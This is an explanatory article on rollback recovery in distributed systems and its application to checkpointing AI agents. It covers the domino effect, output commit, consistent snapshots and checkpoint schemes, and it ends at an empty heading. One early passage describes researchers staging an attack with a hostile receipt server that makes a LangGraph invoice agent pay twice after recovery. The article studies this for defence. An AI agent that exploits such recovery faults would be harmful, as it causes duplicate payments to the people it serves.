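# The domino effect and the output commit problem in rollback recovery, and what they mean for AI agents

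## Processes, checkpoints and the outside world

Rollback recovery lets a computer system survive failures. As the system runs, it saves copies of its state, called checkpoints. When part of the system fails, that part returns to a checkpoint, discards whatever it did after that checkpoint and continues from there. A single program working alone needs little more than this. When several programs exchange messages, returning one to a checkpoint may force others to return too, sometimes all the way to the start. This is called the domino effect. A system also cannot take back emails or money it has sent, so it has to decide when an output can safely leave. This is called the output commit problem. Engineers have worked on both problems since the 1970s, and both now matter for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out.

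In a small example from *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) set up an agent to pay invoices. It ran on LangGraph, a software framework that runs an agent's work as a series of steps and saves a checkpoint after each one. The agent verified an invoice and asked the user for approval. The user approved, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint. The next step submitted the payment and then tried to fetch a receipt. The payment went through, but the receipt server returned an error, so the step never finished and LangGraph saved no checkpoint for it. On recovery, the agent went back to the latest checkpoint, which showed an approved invoice and no payment, and paid again.

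Wu and colleagues staged this as an attack, using a hostile receipt server designed to fail. A crash or a dropped connection at the same moment would have had the same effect. LangGraph restored the untampered checkpoint exactly, but the restored state no longer matched the bank's records.

### Processes that fail by stopping

The usual model comes from *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002). A system is a fixed number of processes that communicate only by sending messages. A process is any part of the system with its own state. Processes share no memory or clock, and each can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives (Chandy and Lamport, *Distributed Snapshots*, 1985).

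No process can therefore capture the whole system at one instant. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which is too wide for one picture. Several photographers must each capture part of it at slightly different moments, and they cannot make the birds hold still. The combined picture must still be meaningful, so the first step in the theory is to define "meaningful".

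In this model, a process fails by stopping and losing its volatile state, meaning everything it held only in working memory. This is called fail-stop, and it is a convenient assumption because a failing process does no damage before it stops. Real machines don't always fail so cleanly. Krishna, Vaidya and Pradhan (1994) call the fail-stop processor a useful abstraction but an expensive one to implement, and they designed a recovery scheme for processors that take some time to detect their own errors. It can also be hard to tell whether a process has stopped. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, pointed out that without physical time a failed process looks just like one that is pausing between events. A user concludes that a system has crashed only because the answer has taken too long. Similarly, a subagent (an agent to which another agent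 hands part of a task) can look as if it has failed when it is waiting on a slow model. Software that times out too early and starts a replacement may leave two subagents doing the same work.

The fail-stop assumption leaves out a kind of failure that is important for agents. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong company keeps running, and every later checkpoint preserves the mistake. Elnozahy and colleagues explicitly exclude failures in which a process continues and behaves arbitrarily. Rollback can still help, but only after someone has noticed the error and found a checkpoint from before it, and the model provides no way to do either.

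Checkpoints have to live somewhere that the failure does not reach. This is stable storage, and Elnozahy and colleagues warn that people often confuse it with a disk. What qualifies depends on which failures the designer means to tolerate:

- If only one process can fail at a time, the working memory of another process is enough.
- If any number of processes can fail but their machines come back, a local disk in each machine will do.
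- If a machine can be lost for good, the checkpoint must sit on a lasting medium outside it, for instance a file system that keeps copies on several machines.

By this standard, the disk of a temporary cloud workspace is not stable storage for an agent whose workspace disappears in a crash. Wu and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent checks a deployment manifest, the file that specifies what a server should run, in a temporary workspace. The framework durably records that the manifest is valid. After a crash, the software rebuilds the workspace from its original template, but the framework restores the record that validation succeeded. The agent may then deploy a manifest that nobody validated.

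### Which saved states fit together

Recovery needs one state for each process, and the states have to be compatible. Chandy and Lamport explain the difficulty with two processes, *p* and *q*, that pass a single token back and forth. Suppose *p* records its state while it holds the token. It then sends the token to *q*, and *q* records its state after the token arrives. Each record is accurate. Put together, they show two tokens in a system that has only ever had one. (In Chandy and Lamport's own version the second record catches the token on its way between the two processes, with the same result.)

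With the timing reversed, *p* records its state after sending the token and *q* records its state before receiving it. Neither process has the token in these recorded states. This combination is possible because it occurs whenever the token is in transit.

A consistent state is a set of process states in which every message shown as received is also shown as sent. It can include messages that have been sent but not yet received. If a state shows a message as received but never sent, a system that restarts from it is continuing a history that could not have happened. Chandy and Lamport also express this condition using message counts. For a channel from *p* to *q* that delivers messages in order, let *n* be the number of messages *p* had sent when it recorded its state, and *m* the number *q* had received when it recorded its own. Consistency requires *n* ≥ *m*. If *n* is larger, messages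 *m* + 1 to *n* are in transit and belong to the recorded state of the channel.

If the system promises reliable delivery, messages in transit are harmless only if recovery also restores them. Elnozahy and colleagues note that a system built on an unreliable network can ignore this requirement, because its programs already have to cope with lost messages. If a main agent and its subagent both return to a point where the main agent has sent a task but the subagent hasn't received it, the state is consistent, but the main agent will wait forever unless something delivers the task again.

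A failure can easily leave processes in states that could not occur together in a correct run. Suppose a process sends a message, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. The receiver now holds a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent. If the sender might not produce the same message again, the receiver has to roll back too. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, the state they reach together is acceptable if a correct run without failures could have passed through it and it agrees with what the system has already shown the outside world. The system need not have actually been in that state before the failure.

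All of this rests on a relation that Lamport called "happened before". One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

The relation covers only messages sent through the system, and Lamport gave an example of what it misses. A person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no record of the call. Information often passes between agents outside the system too. A user pastes one agent's answer into a conversation with another agent, or one agent edits a web page that another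 later reads. If the first agent then rolls back, its software has no record that the second one depends on it.

### What cannot go back

The standard examples of an irreversible output are a printer printing a character and a cash machine giving money to a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues fit such devices into the model by treating everything outside the system as one special process. This process exchanges messages with the system, but it cannot fail, keeps no state, takes no part in recovery and never rolls back.

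Before the system sends an output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. The outside world may also be unable to repeat an input. A customer, for example, may not type the same request twice, so systems commonly save each input on stable storage before the program processes it. Both precautions take time. Elnozahy and colleagues measure the effect by how long an input or output is delayed and how much the system slows down.

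They also adopt Strom and Yemini's (1985) test of correct recovery, which requires the internal state after recovery to be consistent with the behaviour that outsiders observed before the failure. The invoice agent fails this test. Its internal state was valid on its own, since an invoice can be approved but unpaid. But the bank had already seen a payment, and no correct history contains both that payment and a restart from "unpaid". So a state can satisfy every condition on messages between processes and still be the wrong state to resume from.

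In the classical model, the outside world keeps no state, like a printer, but agents constantly read from outside systems that do, such as banks, and those systems keep changing. Wu and colleagues describe a recovered agent as a mixture of the states that the checkpoint restored, the states of any internal processes that the checkpoint did not cover, and the current state of the outside world. In one of their examples, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. After one of them leaves the company, the agent rolls back to the old list and sends that person the next document. The list was correct when the agent saved it, so the error comes from a later change in the outside world rather than from a repeated action.

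### What counts as a process in an agent system

It is tempting to treat an agent as one process. Wu and colleagues divide it more finely, counting as a process any component whose state evolves independently, whether or not the operating system runs it as a separate program. On that reading an agent system typically contains:

- the main agent, with its plan and its progress through the task;
- each subagent;
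- the conversation record, which the framework keeps and feeds back to the model;
- the tool runtime, where commands and programs execute;
- the files in the workspace.

Messages between processes include instructions from one agent to another and the results that tools return. The language model doesn't need to be treated as a separate process, because it usually retains nothing from one call to the next. Any apparent memory is text that the software sends it again. The model does make the system nondeterministic, because it may produce different words, and so different actions, when given the same text twice.

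In practice, two components are separate processes if one can be rolled back while the other stays as it is. Cline, a coding agent in a programmer's editor, lets the user restore the project files, the task history or both. The files and the history are therefore separate processes, and a user can combine inconsistent states of the two. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that repairs a vulnerable file, tests the repaired version and notes in its conversation that the tests passed. If the file is then restored to its state before the repair, but the conversation is kept from after the tests, the agent may submit the vulnerable file as tested. The two-token problem can therefore occur within a system that most people would describe as a single agent.

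A checkpoint's recovery boundary is the set of components it restores. Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpointing systems for agents and found three common boundaries. Some systems, including LangGraph, save the state that the framework manages, such as messages and pending steps, but not the files. Others, including Cline, save the project files. A third group saves a whole computing environment. For example, E2B, which rents out isolated cloud machines for agents, copies both the file system and the memory of running programs.

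The wider boundary changes what counts as outside. Rolling back an E2B machine also rolls back a practice mail server running inside it, but not the company's real mail server. Even the widest of these boundaries does not include the bank.

### From 1975 to the agents of 2026

The term "domino effect" dates from a 1975 paper by Brian Randell of Newcastle University. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, define it as the danger that a single error makes interacting processes with uncoordinated recovery lose all ability to recover. The 1975 paper also proposed a remedy called "conversations", a recovery strategy for interacting processes. It was concerned mainly with design faults left in the software rather than broken hardware (Randell 1978, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of the paper). Such faults are closer to the problems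 agents have than the failures assumed by the fail-stop model that later work adopted.

Much of the rest came from two papers published in 1985. Chandy and Lamport showed how processes can record a consistent state while they go on working. Strom and Yemini introduced optimistic recovery, in which processes act on messages before they reach stable storage and keep track of what depends on what. Under the method described in a patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message can leave the system only once everything that causally led to it is on stable storage. Elnozahy and colleagues also credit Strom and Yemini with the output commit problem. They surveyed the field in 2002, with long-running applications such as scientific computing and telecommunications in mind.

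Agents have renewed interest in rollback recovery because they too run for a long time, and restarting from scratch loses a lot of work. They also act on the outside world far more freely than a scientific computation does. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did, and 42% reported losing revenue to agent failures. Several recent systems make checkpoints of agents faster or more complete. DeltaBox saves and restores files and running programs more quickly, and AgentRewind saves an agent's context along with its environment. Wu and colleagues argue that better checkpoints will not be enough, because a payment or an approval can make even a perfect checkpoint out of date.

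## Working out how far a rollback spreads

If a process rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must roll back to a point before it received that message, or their states will be inconsistent. The receiver may have sent messages of its own during the work it now discards, and the processes that received those must then roll back in the same way. Elnozahy and colleagues call this rollback propagation, and the domino effect is its worst case.

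The rule applies only when the sender goes back. If the receiver goes back, the sender can stay where it is, because the message is in transit again. With a log that let a restarted sender repeat its run exactly, the receiver wouldn't have to go back either, but checkpoints alone don't guarantee an exact repeat.

A process can roll back only to a checkpoint, and the nearest usable one may be much earlier than the message that forced the rollback.

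### One failure, step by step

Suppose a main agent P and a subagent Q work together, each saving its state on its own schedule. P saves at minutes 0, 20, 40 and 60, and Q saves at minutes 0, 10, 30 and 50. P sends Q a message at minutes 2, 22 and 42, and Q sends P a message at minutes 12, 32 and 52. Each message takes three minutes to arrive. Q fails at minute 65.

Q returns to its checkpoint from minute 50, which undoes the message it sent at 52. P received that message at 55. P's checkpoint from minute 60 already includes it, so P can't use that checkpoint and has to go back to 40. The rule then applies to P, and so on:

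| Rollback | Message it undoes | Rollback this forces |
|---|---|---|
| Q to 50 | Q to P, sent 52, received 55 | P to 40 |
| P to 40 | P to Q, sent 42, received 45 | Q to 30 |
| Q to 30 | Q to P, sent 32, received 35 | P to 20 |
| P to 20 | P to Q, sent 22, received 25 | Q to 10 |
| Q to 10 | Q to P, sent 12, received 15 | P to 0 |
| P to 0 | P to Q, sent 2, received 5 | Q to 0 |

Both processes are back at the start, and each has lost 65 minutes of work, for a total of 130 process-minutes. None of the six checkpoints they saved after minute 0 helped, even though Q's latest checkpoint was only 15 minutes old when Q failed, and P's was 5 minutes old.

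The loss comes from overshooting. P only needed to go back to 54 to undo receiving the message at 55, but its nearest earlier checkpoint was at 40. Between 40 and 54, P had sent a message that Q had already received, so Q had to roll back too, and it overshot in the same way.

The amount of work lost depends heavily on which process fails and when. If P instead of Q had failed at minute 65, P would have returned to its checkpoint at minute 60. It had sent nothing since then, so Q could have carried on, and only 5 minutes of work would have been lost. If Q had failed at minute 51, just before sending its last message, the loss would have been one minute. An operator can therefore learn very little about how much work is at risk from the age of the latest checkpoints.

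Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) made the same point with three processes, each of which had saved three checkpoints after a common starting point. If the first process fails, it returns to its third checkpoint and the other two are unaffected. If the second fails and returns to its third checkpoint, the first has to go back to its second. If the third fails, all three go back to the start. They add that without a planned set of matching checkpoints, a process may have no recovery line at all, in which case they call it "out of control".

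### Finding the recovery line

A person can apply the rule by hand to two processes and six messages, but larger systems need an algorithm. The one Elnozahy and colleagues describe starts collecting information long before a failure.

Each process numbers the intervals between its checkpoints and tags every message it sends with its name and the number of its current interval. Q sends its message at minute 52, during its fourth interval, which began at minute 50, so the message carries the tag (Q, 4). P receives the message during its third interval, which runs from minute 40 to minute 60, and records that its interval 3 depends on Q's interval 4. P saves this record to stable storage with its next checkpoint.

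After a failure, the recovering process requests notes from all the others. Each stops work and replies with its saved notes and any from its current interval. The failed process has lost the notes it made since its last checkpoint, but this does no harm because they concern work it is about to discard.

The recovering process then builds a rollback-dependency graph. Each checkpoint is a node, and so is each process's state at the moment of the failure. A node stands for the work that ends there, so the node P 60 stands for what P did between 40 and 60. An arrow from one node to another means that discarding the first piece of work forces the system to discard the second. The arrows come from two places:

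- Each node has an arrow to the next node of the same process, because a process that discards one interval also discards everything after it.
- Each message gives an arrow from the interval in which the sender sent it to the interval in which the receiver received it.

In the example, the six messages happen to give a single chain:

Q 65 → P 60 → Q 50 → P 40 → Q 30 → P 20 → Q 10

The algorithm marks the state of every failed process, then follows the arrows and marks every node it can reach. The last unmarked node of each process belongs to the recovery line. In the example, the algorithm starts from Q 65 and marks every checkpoint except the first two. It also marks P's current state, because an arrow leads there from P 60. The recovery line is therefore P 0 and Q 0, as before.

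If P fails instead, the algorithm starts from P 65. No arrow leaves that node, because P sent nothing after minute 60, so the recovery line is P 60 and Q's current state. The recovering process works out the line and sends it to the other processes. Any process whose current state is on the line resumes work, and the others roll back.

Elnozahy and colleagues describe a second version, the checkpoint graph, in which each message arrow starts one checkpoint earlier. The arrow for Q's last message runs from Q 50 to P 60. Two checkpoints joined by such an arrow can't both be in the recovery line. In this case, P 60 shows the message as received, but Q 50 doesn't show it as sent. The two graphs always produce the same recovery line.

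If a message leaves no note, its arrow is missing from both graphs, and the algorithm may choose an inconsistent line. Randell and colleagues recommend assuming that information has passed between two processes unless the system can establish that it has not. This is safe but can force much larger rollbacks. For agents that share files or web pages, it could mean treating every agent with access as affected.

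They also allow an exception for receivers that don't rely on the accuracy of what they receive. For instance, a process that only monitors another's progress may not need to roll back when the other does. The system has to be able to identify the messages this exception covers, so somebody usually has to label them.

### Checkpoints that can never help

Most of the checkpoints in the example became unusable once the next few messages arrived, whichever process went on to fail. For example, P's checkpoint from minute 20 can't be paired with Q's checkpoint from minute 10, because it includes a message that Q sent at minute 12. It can't be paired with Q's checkpoint from minute 30 either, because that one includes a message that P didn't send until minute 22. Only a checkpoint that Q saved between minutes 12 and 25 would have worked, and Q saved none.

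With more than two processes, the obstacle can run through several others and is harder to spot. Netzer and Xu (1993), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Consistent Global Snapshots*, solved the general problem, which had been open until then, with an idea they called a zigzag path. It extends Lamport's "happened before" relation. Garcia, Vieira and Buzato (2017), in *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, define a zigzag path from checkpoint A to checkpoint B as a sequence of messages in which:

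- A's process sends the first message after saving A;
- the process that receives each message sends the next one, in the same checkpoint interval or a later one;
- B's process receives the last message before saving B.

The path can zigzag because of the words "in the same checkpoint interval". A process may have sent the next message before it received the previous one, as long as it saved no checkpoint in between. The path can therefore run backwards in time, unlike a chain of causes and effects.

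P's checkpoint at minute 20 has a zigzag path to itself, called a zigzag cycle or Z-cycle. P sends a message at 22, after the checkpoint, and Q receives it at 25. Q had sent P a message at 12, earlier in the same interval (10 to 30), and P received it at 15, before the checkpoint.

A checkpoint on a Z-cycle can never belong to a consistent state, which follows from applying the propagation rule repeatedly. Suppose a consistent state did include such a checkpoint. The first message on the cycle was sent after the checkpoint, so it is unsent in that state, and its receiver must be at a checkpoint taken before it arrived. The receiver sent the next message in the same interval in which the first arrived, or in a later one, so the next message is unsent too. Repeating this step around the cycle shows that the last message is also unsent. But the last message arrived before the original checkpoint,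 so the state records it as received but not sent, which contradicts the assumption that the state is consistent.

Conversely, a checkpoint that is not on a Z-cycle can belong to some consistent state. Garcia and colleagues call a checkpoint "useless" exactly when it is on a Z-cycle. More generally, a set of checkpoints from different processes can belong to the same consistent state if and only if no zigzag path leads from any checkpoint in the set to itself or to another in the set.

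Baldoni, Quaglia and Raynal (1997), in *Consistent Data Checkpoints in Distributed Database Systems*, proved a version of this result for databases, where transactions take the place of messages. Their proof also shows how to fill in the missing checkpoints. Each data object not yet in the set contributes its earliest checkpoint from which no path leads to any checkpoint already chosen, and the completed set is always consistent.

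Baldoni and colleagues also give an example of what they call a hidden dependence. Seven transactions update four data objects. Two of the objects have checkpoints that can't belong to the same consistent state, even though neither checkpoint causally depends on the other. A third object's earlier checkpoint is too old to go with one of them, and its next checkpoint is too recent to go with the other. A system that checks only for causal dependence between checkpoints would miss this conflict.

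Five of the six later checkpoints in the P and Q example are on Z-cycles: P 20, P 40, Q 10, Q 30 and Q 50. P 60 is not on one because P sent nothing after it, so no path can start there. P 60 didn't help when Q failed, but if Q had saved again at, say, minute 66, that checkpoint and P 60 would have formed a consistent pair.

Preventing useless checkpoints is easy to get wrong. Two published checkpointing methods, FINE and Lazy-FINE, were designed to prevent them while saving less often than earlier methods, but Garcia and colleagues proved that both can still produce useless checkpoints.

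### How many checkpoints to keep

A system whose processes save checkpoints independently can't keep only the latest checkpoint of each process, because it may need a much older one. It also can't keep every checkpoint forever. The usual method is to work out the recovery line for the worst case, in which every process fails at once, and delete the checkpoints before it. In the example, just before minute 65, the worst-case line is still at the start, so this method keeps all eight checkpoints.

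Elnozahy and colleagues describe a better method, which finds one recovery line for each process that might fail and keeps only the checkpoints on those lines. The system needs P 60 if P fails, and P 0 and Q 0 if Q fails. It can therefore delete the other five checkpoints, which are exactly the ones on Z-cycles.

*N* processes never have more than *N*(*N* + 1)/2 useful checkpoints. With two processes the limit is 3, which the example reaches, and with ten it is 55. This bound is tight, meaning that some patterns of messages require that many. It limits storage but not lost work, because a system can keep the smallest possible set of checkpoints and still have to restart from the beginning.

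### What makes a domino effect possible

Each step of the domino effect requires a process that sent a message and later received another without taking a checkpoint in between. Undoing the receipt also undoes the earlier send, so the rollback moves further into the past.

Russell (1980), in *State Restoration in Systems of Communicating Processes*, studied recovery with three operations: MARK saves a state, RESTORE returns to it, and PURGE discards information that recovery no longer needs. Velardi and Ciciani (1983), in *Recovery Blocks for Communicating Systems*, report Russell's result that each process can keep a history of the messages it has received. A process that rolls back can then reread those messages, so the senders don't have to roll back and resend them.

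A simple pattern rules out the domino effect. After each checkpoint, a process does all its receiving before any of its sending, and it takes another checkpoint before it receives again. If a rollback undoes a message, the receiver goes back to its last checkpoint before that message arrived. Between that checkpoint and the arrival, the receiver only received messages, so any sent messages it undoes were sent after the arrival. The rollback may still spread to other processes, but it can't keep reaching further into the past.

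In the P and Q example, every interval that contains both a sent and a received message has them in the wrong order. To follow Russell's pattern, P would have had to save just before receiving each message, at minutes 14, 34 and 54, and Q would have had to do the same at 24 and 44. When Q failed at 65 and returned to 50, P would then have gone back only to 54. The rollback would have stopped there because P had sent nothing after that point. The total loss would have been 26 process-minutes instead of 130.

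Following the pattern takes five more checkpoints, and this failure would have used only one of them. The pattern is also stricter than necessary, since a system can break it and still never have a domino effect. But it helps identify designs at risk, such as an agent that saves its state, hands out a task and then waits for the result. That agent breaks the pattern in every round unless it saves again before taking the result.

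### How often it happens

There is little evidence on how far rollbacks spread, and the most detailed figures come from a mathematical model rather than running systems. *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes* (Shin and Lee, 1984) models processes that save their state and communicate at random times, independently of each other. It calculates the time between one recovery line and the next, which limits how far a rollback can reach.

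In the model's basic case, three processes save at the same average rate, and each pair communicates at that rate too. A new recovery line appears on average about every 2.6 checkpoint intervals, where one interval is the average time between two saves by the same process. The model's rates imply that about half the gaps between recovery lines end almost immediately, because the next event is another save, while the rest last nearly five checkpoint intervals on average. A failure is much more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the typical loss is worse than the average gap suggests.

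Shin and Lee also varied how often processes saved and communicated. When one process saved three times as often as another, with the total number of saves unchanged, the average gap grew to about 3.4 intervals. Uneven communication made almost no difference as long as the processes saved equally often. Adding more processes made the gap grow steeply, which suggests it could be large for big teams of agents that save independently.

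These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Real processes don't communicate at random, and a regular exchange like the one between P and Q can prevent new recovery lines indefinitely. Shin and Lee also assume that any message crossing between two saves rules out a recovery line, even if the message is only in transit. A system that can redeliver messages in transit would therefore have recovery lines more often than they calculated.

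*Characterization of consistent global checkpoints in large-scale distributed systems* (1995) warns that in large systems the probability of a domino effect "could be no longer negligible" when processes save independently. This gives reason for concern but doesn't measure the probability. Anyone who runs such a system can get a better estimate from its own records by replaying the message history through the recovery-line algorithm, supposing that each process fails at each moment in turn.

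## Choosing when each process saves its state

P and Q lost all their work because each saved on its own schedule, and the system looked for matching checkpoints only after Q had failed. *A distributed domino-effect free recovery algorithm* (1984) separates recovery methods by when they build the recovery line. A system that builds the line during rollback risks the domino effect, while one that builds it as processes save their state always has a usable line in stable storage.

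Building the recovery line in advance adds overhead. In coordinated checkpointing, processes exchange extra messages so that they save as a group. In communication-induced checkpointing, they send no extra messages, but data attached to their ordinary messages triggers extra checkpoints. Uncoordinated checkpointing does neither, and each process saves independently.

### Saving independently

Uncoordinated checkpointing is attractive because each process can save its state when doing so takes little work. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a process that saves when it has little state to write. An agent could save just after deleting a large temporary dataset instead of just before.

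In return, the system has to store several checkpoints per process, delete the useless ones, and search for a recovery line after every failure.

Moments when saving adds little overhead can also be hard to find. In the 1999 paper *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues looked for them in long-running scientific programs. Either the program was too complex for them to work out a sensible policy, or no point in it was better than any other. Saving at random times gave the same results as saving at regular intervals.

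Independent saving works best when processes exchange few messages, or when messages flow in only one direction. Suppose A sends to B and B sends to C, but nothing comes back. A rollback of A can force B to roll back, and then C, but a rollback of C can never force A to roll back. Each process goes back at most one checkpoint interval further than the process before it, so the domino effect can't occur. The system must still redeliver messages in transit.

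### Stopping everyone to save

The simplest form of coordinated checkpointing stops the whole system for each save:

1. One process, the coordinator, saves a checkpoint and asks all the others to save too.
2. Each process stops working, clears its channels of messages already on their way, saves a tentative checkpoint and replies.
3. Once the coordinator has every reply, it tells all the processes to commit.
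4. Each process makes its tentative checkpoint permanent, deletes its previous one and resumes work.

The two phases protect the system if something fails halfway. Suppose P deleted its old checkpoint as soon as it had a new one, and Q then crashed before saving. P's new checkpoint might show a message as received that Q's old checkpoint doesn't show as sent, and P would have no earlier checkpoint to return to. Koo and Toueg proved in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems* (1986) that any scheme able to survive such failures needs room for two checkpoints per process. The only exception is a system that can send each message and then save its state as one indivisible step.

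Recovery is then easy, because every process restarts from its latest permanent checkpoint. If P and Q had saved together at minutes 10, 30 and 50, they would have taken six checkpoints, the same number as before. Q's failure at minute 65 would have sent both back to minute 50, losing 30 process-minutes instead of 130.

However, joint saving loses more work in some failures. When P failed at minute 65 under the independent schedule, only 5 minutes of work were lost. Under the joint schedule, both processes go back to minute 50 and lose 30 process-minutes in total. *Performance Evaluation of Checkpoint/Restart Techniques For MPI Applications on Amazon Cloud* (Abdel Azeem and Helal, 2023) describes this as normal for coordinated systems, where all processes roll back even if only one has failed. A system that also kept dependency notes could leave Q running and lose only 15 minutes, as long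 as it redelivered the message Q sent at minute 52.

The other major drawback is waiting, since no process can resume until the slowest one has saved. If nine agents wait two minutes for a tenth to finish running its tests, the team loses 18 agent-minutes to one save. The team may also have to hold outputs until a joint checkpoint.

Processes can use clocks instead of the request messages to decide when to save. Koo and Toueg point out that a rule such as "save on the hour" isn't enough, because the clocks of different machines never agree perfectly. A process might save at one o'clock on its own clock and then send a message that arrives before one o'clock on the receiver's clock. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a version that allows for this. After saving, each process waits for a period equal to the largest possible difference between clocks plus the longest time it takes to detect a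 failure. If no failure has been detected by then, every process has saved. During the wait, processes either hold back their messages or label them with the number of their latest checkpoint.

### Saving while work continues

Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm coordinates the saves without stopping anyone. It uses a special message called a marker, which has no effect on the application. Any process can start a snapshot by saving its state and sending a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there. The other processes follow two rules:

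- When a process receives its first marker, it saves its state before accepting anything more from that channel. It records the channel as empty and sends markers on all its own outgoing channels.
- On every other incoming channel, it records the messages that arrive after it saved and before the marker does. These messages were in transit, and recovery can deliver them again.

The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel. Ten processes that all communicate with one another have 90 one-way channels, so a snapshot takes 90 short messages.

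The algorithm needs channels that deliver messages in order. Suppose P saves, sends Q a marker and then sends Q a task. If the task arrives first, Q saves after receiving it, so Q's checkpoint includes a task that P's checkpoint doesn't show as sent. On channels that can reorder messages, P can attach either the marker or the number of its latest checkpoint to every message it sends after saving. If P attaches the number, a receiver whose latest checkpoint has a lower number saves before it processes the message.

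A snapshot may record a state that the system was never in. Suppose P saves its state, then sends Q the marker followed by the task. Before either arrives, Q sends P a progress report. Q then receives the marker and saves its state. The snapshot shows the report in transit and the task not yet sent, but in the actual run P sent the task before Q sent the report.

Chandy and Lamport proved that this is harmless. The task and the report were sent independently, so they could have been sent in the opposite order. The proof swaps two neighbouring events whenever the first follows its own process's save and the second precedes another process's save. The first event can't have caused the second, because any message between them would have arrived behind a marker. After enough swaps, every event that precedes a save comes before every event that follows one, and the recorded state is the state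 at the point between them. The system could therefore have passed through that state on its way from the state it was in when the snapshot began to the state it was in when the snapshot ended.

### Asking only the processes that matter

A joint save doesn't always need every process. In Koo and Toueg's scheme, when P saves, Q has to save too only if P's new checkpoint records receiving a message from Q that Q's latest permanent checkpoint doesn't record sending. If P has sent messages to Q but received none from it, Q can keep its old checkpoint, because P's messages would be in transit.

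To apply this test, each process numbers its messages in increasing order. P's request to Q includes the number of the last message P received from Q since P's previous checkpoint. Q compares that number with the number of the first message Q has sent P since Q's last checkpoint. If P's number is at least as high, Q saves a tentative checkpoint and sends similar requests to the processes whose messages it has received. The requests spread along chains of messages until they reach no new processes.

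The replies travel back along the same chains, and a single "no" cancels the whole save. A process that fails before replying is treated as having replied "no". From its tentative save until the final decision, a process sends no application messages, though it may receive them. Koo and Toueg proved that the scheme involves as few processes as possible, because the set of checkpoints would be inconsistent if any process involved, except the one that started the save, kept its old checkpoint.

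If the process that started the save crashes before telling every other process its decision, those that haven't heard must wait until they learn it. They can't safely commit or cancel on their own, because the crashed process might have told another process the opposite. If it restarts without having decided, it can safely cancel, since every process with a tentative checkpoint is still waiting.

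Koo and Toueg also showed that, with unlucky timing, a single failure can make processes roll back forever. Suppose P fails while a message from Q is on its way. P returns to its checkpoint, tells Q to roll back, sends Q a new message and then receives Q's old one. Q rolls back, which undoes the sending of the message P has just received, so P has to roll back again. That undoes the sending of P's new message, which Q has received in the meantime, so Q must roll back again too, and the cycle can repeat. Koo and Toueg's recovery procedure prevents this and also involves as few processes as possible.

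### Letting messages trigger saves

If every process saved its state after each message it sent, with no gap between sending and saving, the latest checkpoints would always be consistent. Saving that often adds a lot of overhead. Saving after every second or third message reduces the overhead, but Koo and Toueg note that it brings back the domino effect.

Communication-induced checkpointing lets processes take voluntary checkpoints when convenient and tries to force additional ones only when necessary. Before processing an incoming message, a process checks whether the message could make existing checkpoints useless. If so, it takes a forced checkpoint first.

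The simplest test is based on Russell's pattern of receiving before sending. A process takes a forced checkpoint before receiving a message if it has sent anything since its last checkpoint. The test needs no information from other processes, but it forces many unnecessary checkpoints.

Briatico, Ciuffoletti and Simoncini's index rule, from 1984, uses a number instead:

- Each process has a counter that starts at 0, and it adds 1 whenever it takes a voluntary checkpoint.
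- It attaches the counter's current value to every message it sends.
- If it receives a message with a higher number than its own, it raises its counter to that number and takes a forced checkpoint before processing the message.

Each checkpoint is numbered with the counter's value at the time, and checkpoints with the same number form a consistent state. Checkpoints numbered 5, for example, would be inconsistent only if a message was sent after the sender's checkpoint but processed before the receiver's. The rule prevents this because such a message carries a number of at least 5, and a receiver whose counter is below 5 must save its state before processing it. If a process's counter skips 5, its first checkpoint with a higher number is used instead.

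In the P and Q example, the index rule forces a save at the arrival of every message except the first. These five forced checkpoints come on top of the six voluntary ones:

| Scheme | Checkpoints after minute 0 | Process-minutes lost if Q fails at 65 | Process-minutes lost if P fails at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 130 | 5 |
| Joint, at minutes 10, 30 and 50 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Index rule | 11 | 25 | 5 |

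The index rule loses the least work, but it needs almost twice as many checkpoints. Later methods try to force fewer. One described by Garcia and colleagues combines the two tests, so a process saves only if it has already sent a message in the current interval and the incoming message carries a higher number than the message it sent. In more elaborate versions, each message carries information about every process's counter and checkpoints. Garcia and colleagues note that no method forces the fewest checkpoints for every pattern of messages.

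Alvisi and colleagues built three communication-induced methods, including the index rule, and found that they performed worse than the theory had suggested. They ran four scientific programs and used the results to check a simulation of larger systems. In every experiment, processes took at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones. Even if a process chose times when saving took little work, other processes' messages still determined when most of its saves happened.

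The methods also scaled badly with the number of processes. Under the index rule, one voluntary save can raise the highest number, which ordinary messages then carry to every other process. With ten processes, a single voluntary save can force nine more. Alvisi and colleagues found that regular or heavy communication forced too many saves, while light, random communication suited the methods better. They also found it very difficult to predict how much storage a run would need. They stress that their results hold only for the programs they studied, all of which were heavy computations.

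Alvisi and colleagues also found a problem that the theory had left out. To avoid delays, systems often write checkpoints to storage in the background. Suppose P begins writing a checkpoint, sends Q a message that forces Q to save, and crashes before its own checkpoint is complete. Q's forced checkpoint may then be useless, because the checkpoint it was meant to match was never completed. P could hold its messages until the write finishes, but that would cause delays. After some debate, the researchers chose to send the messages at once and accept the risk.

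### When coordination is worth the cost

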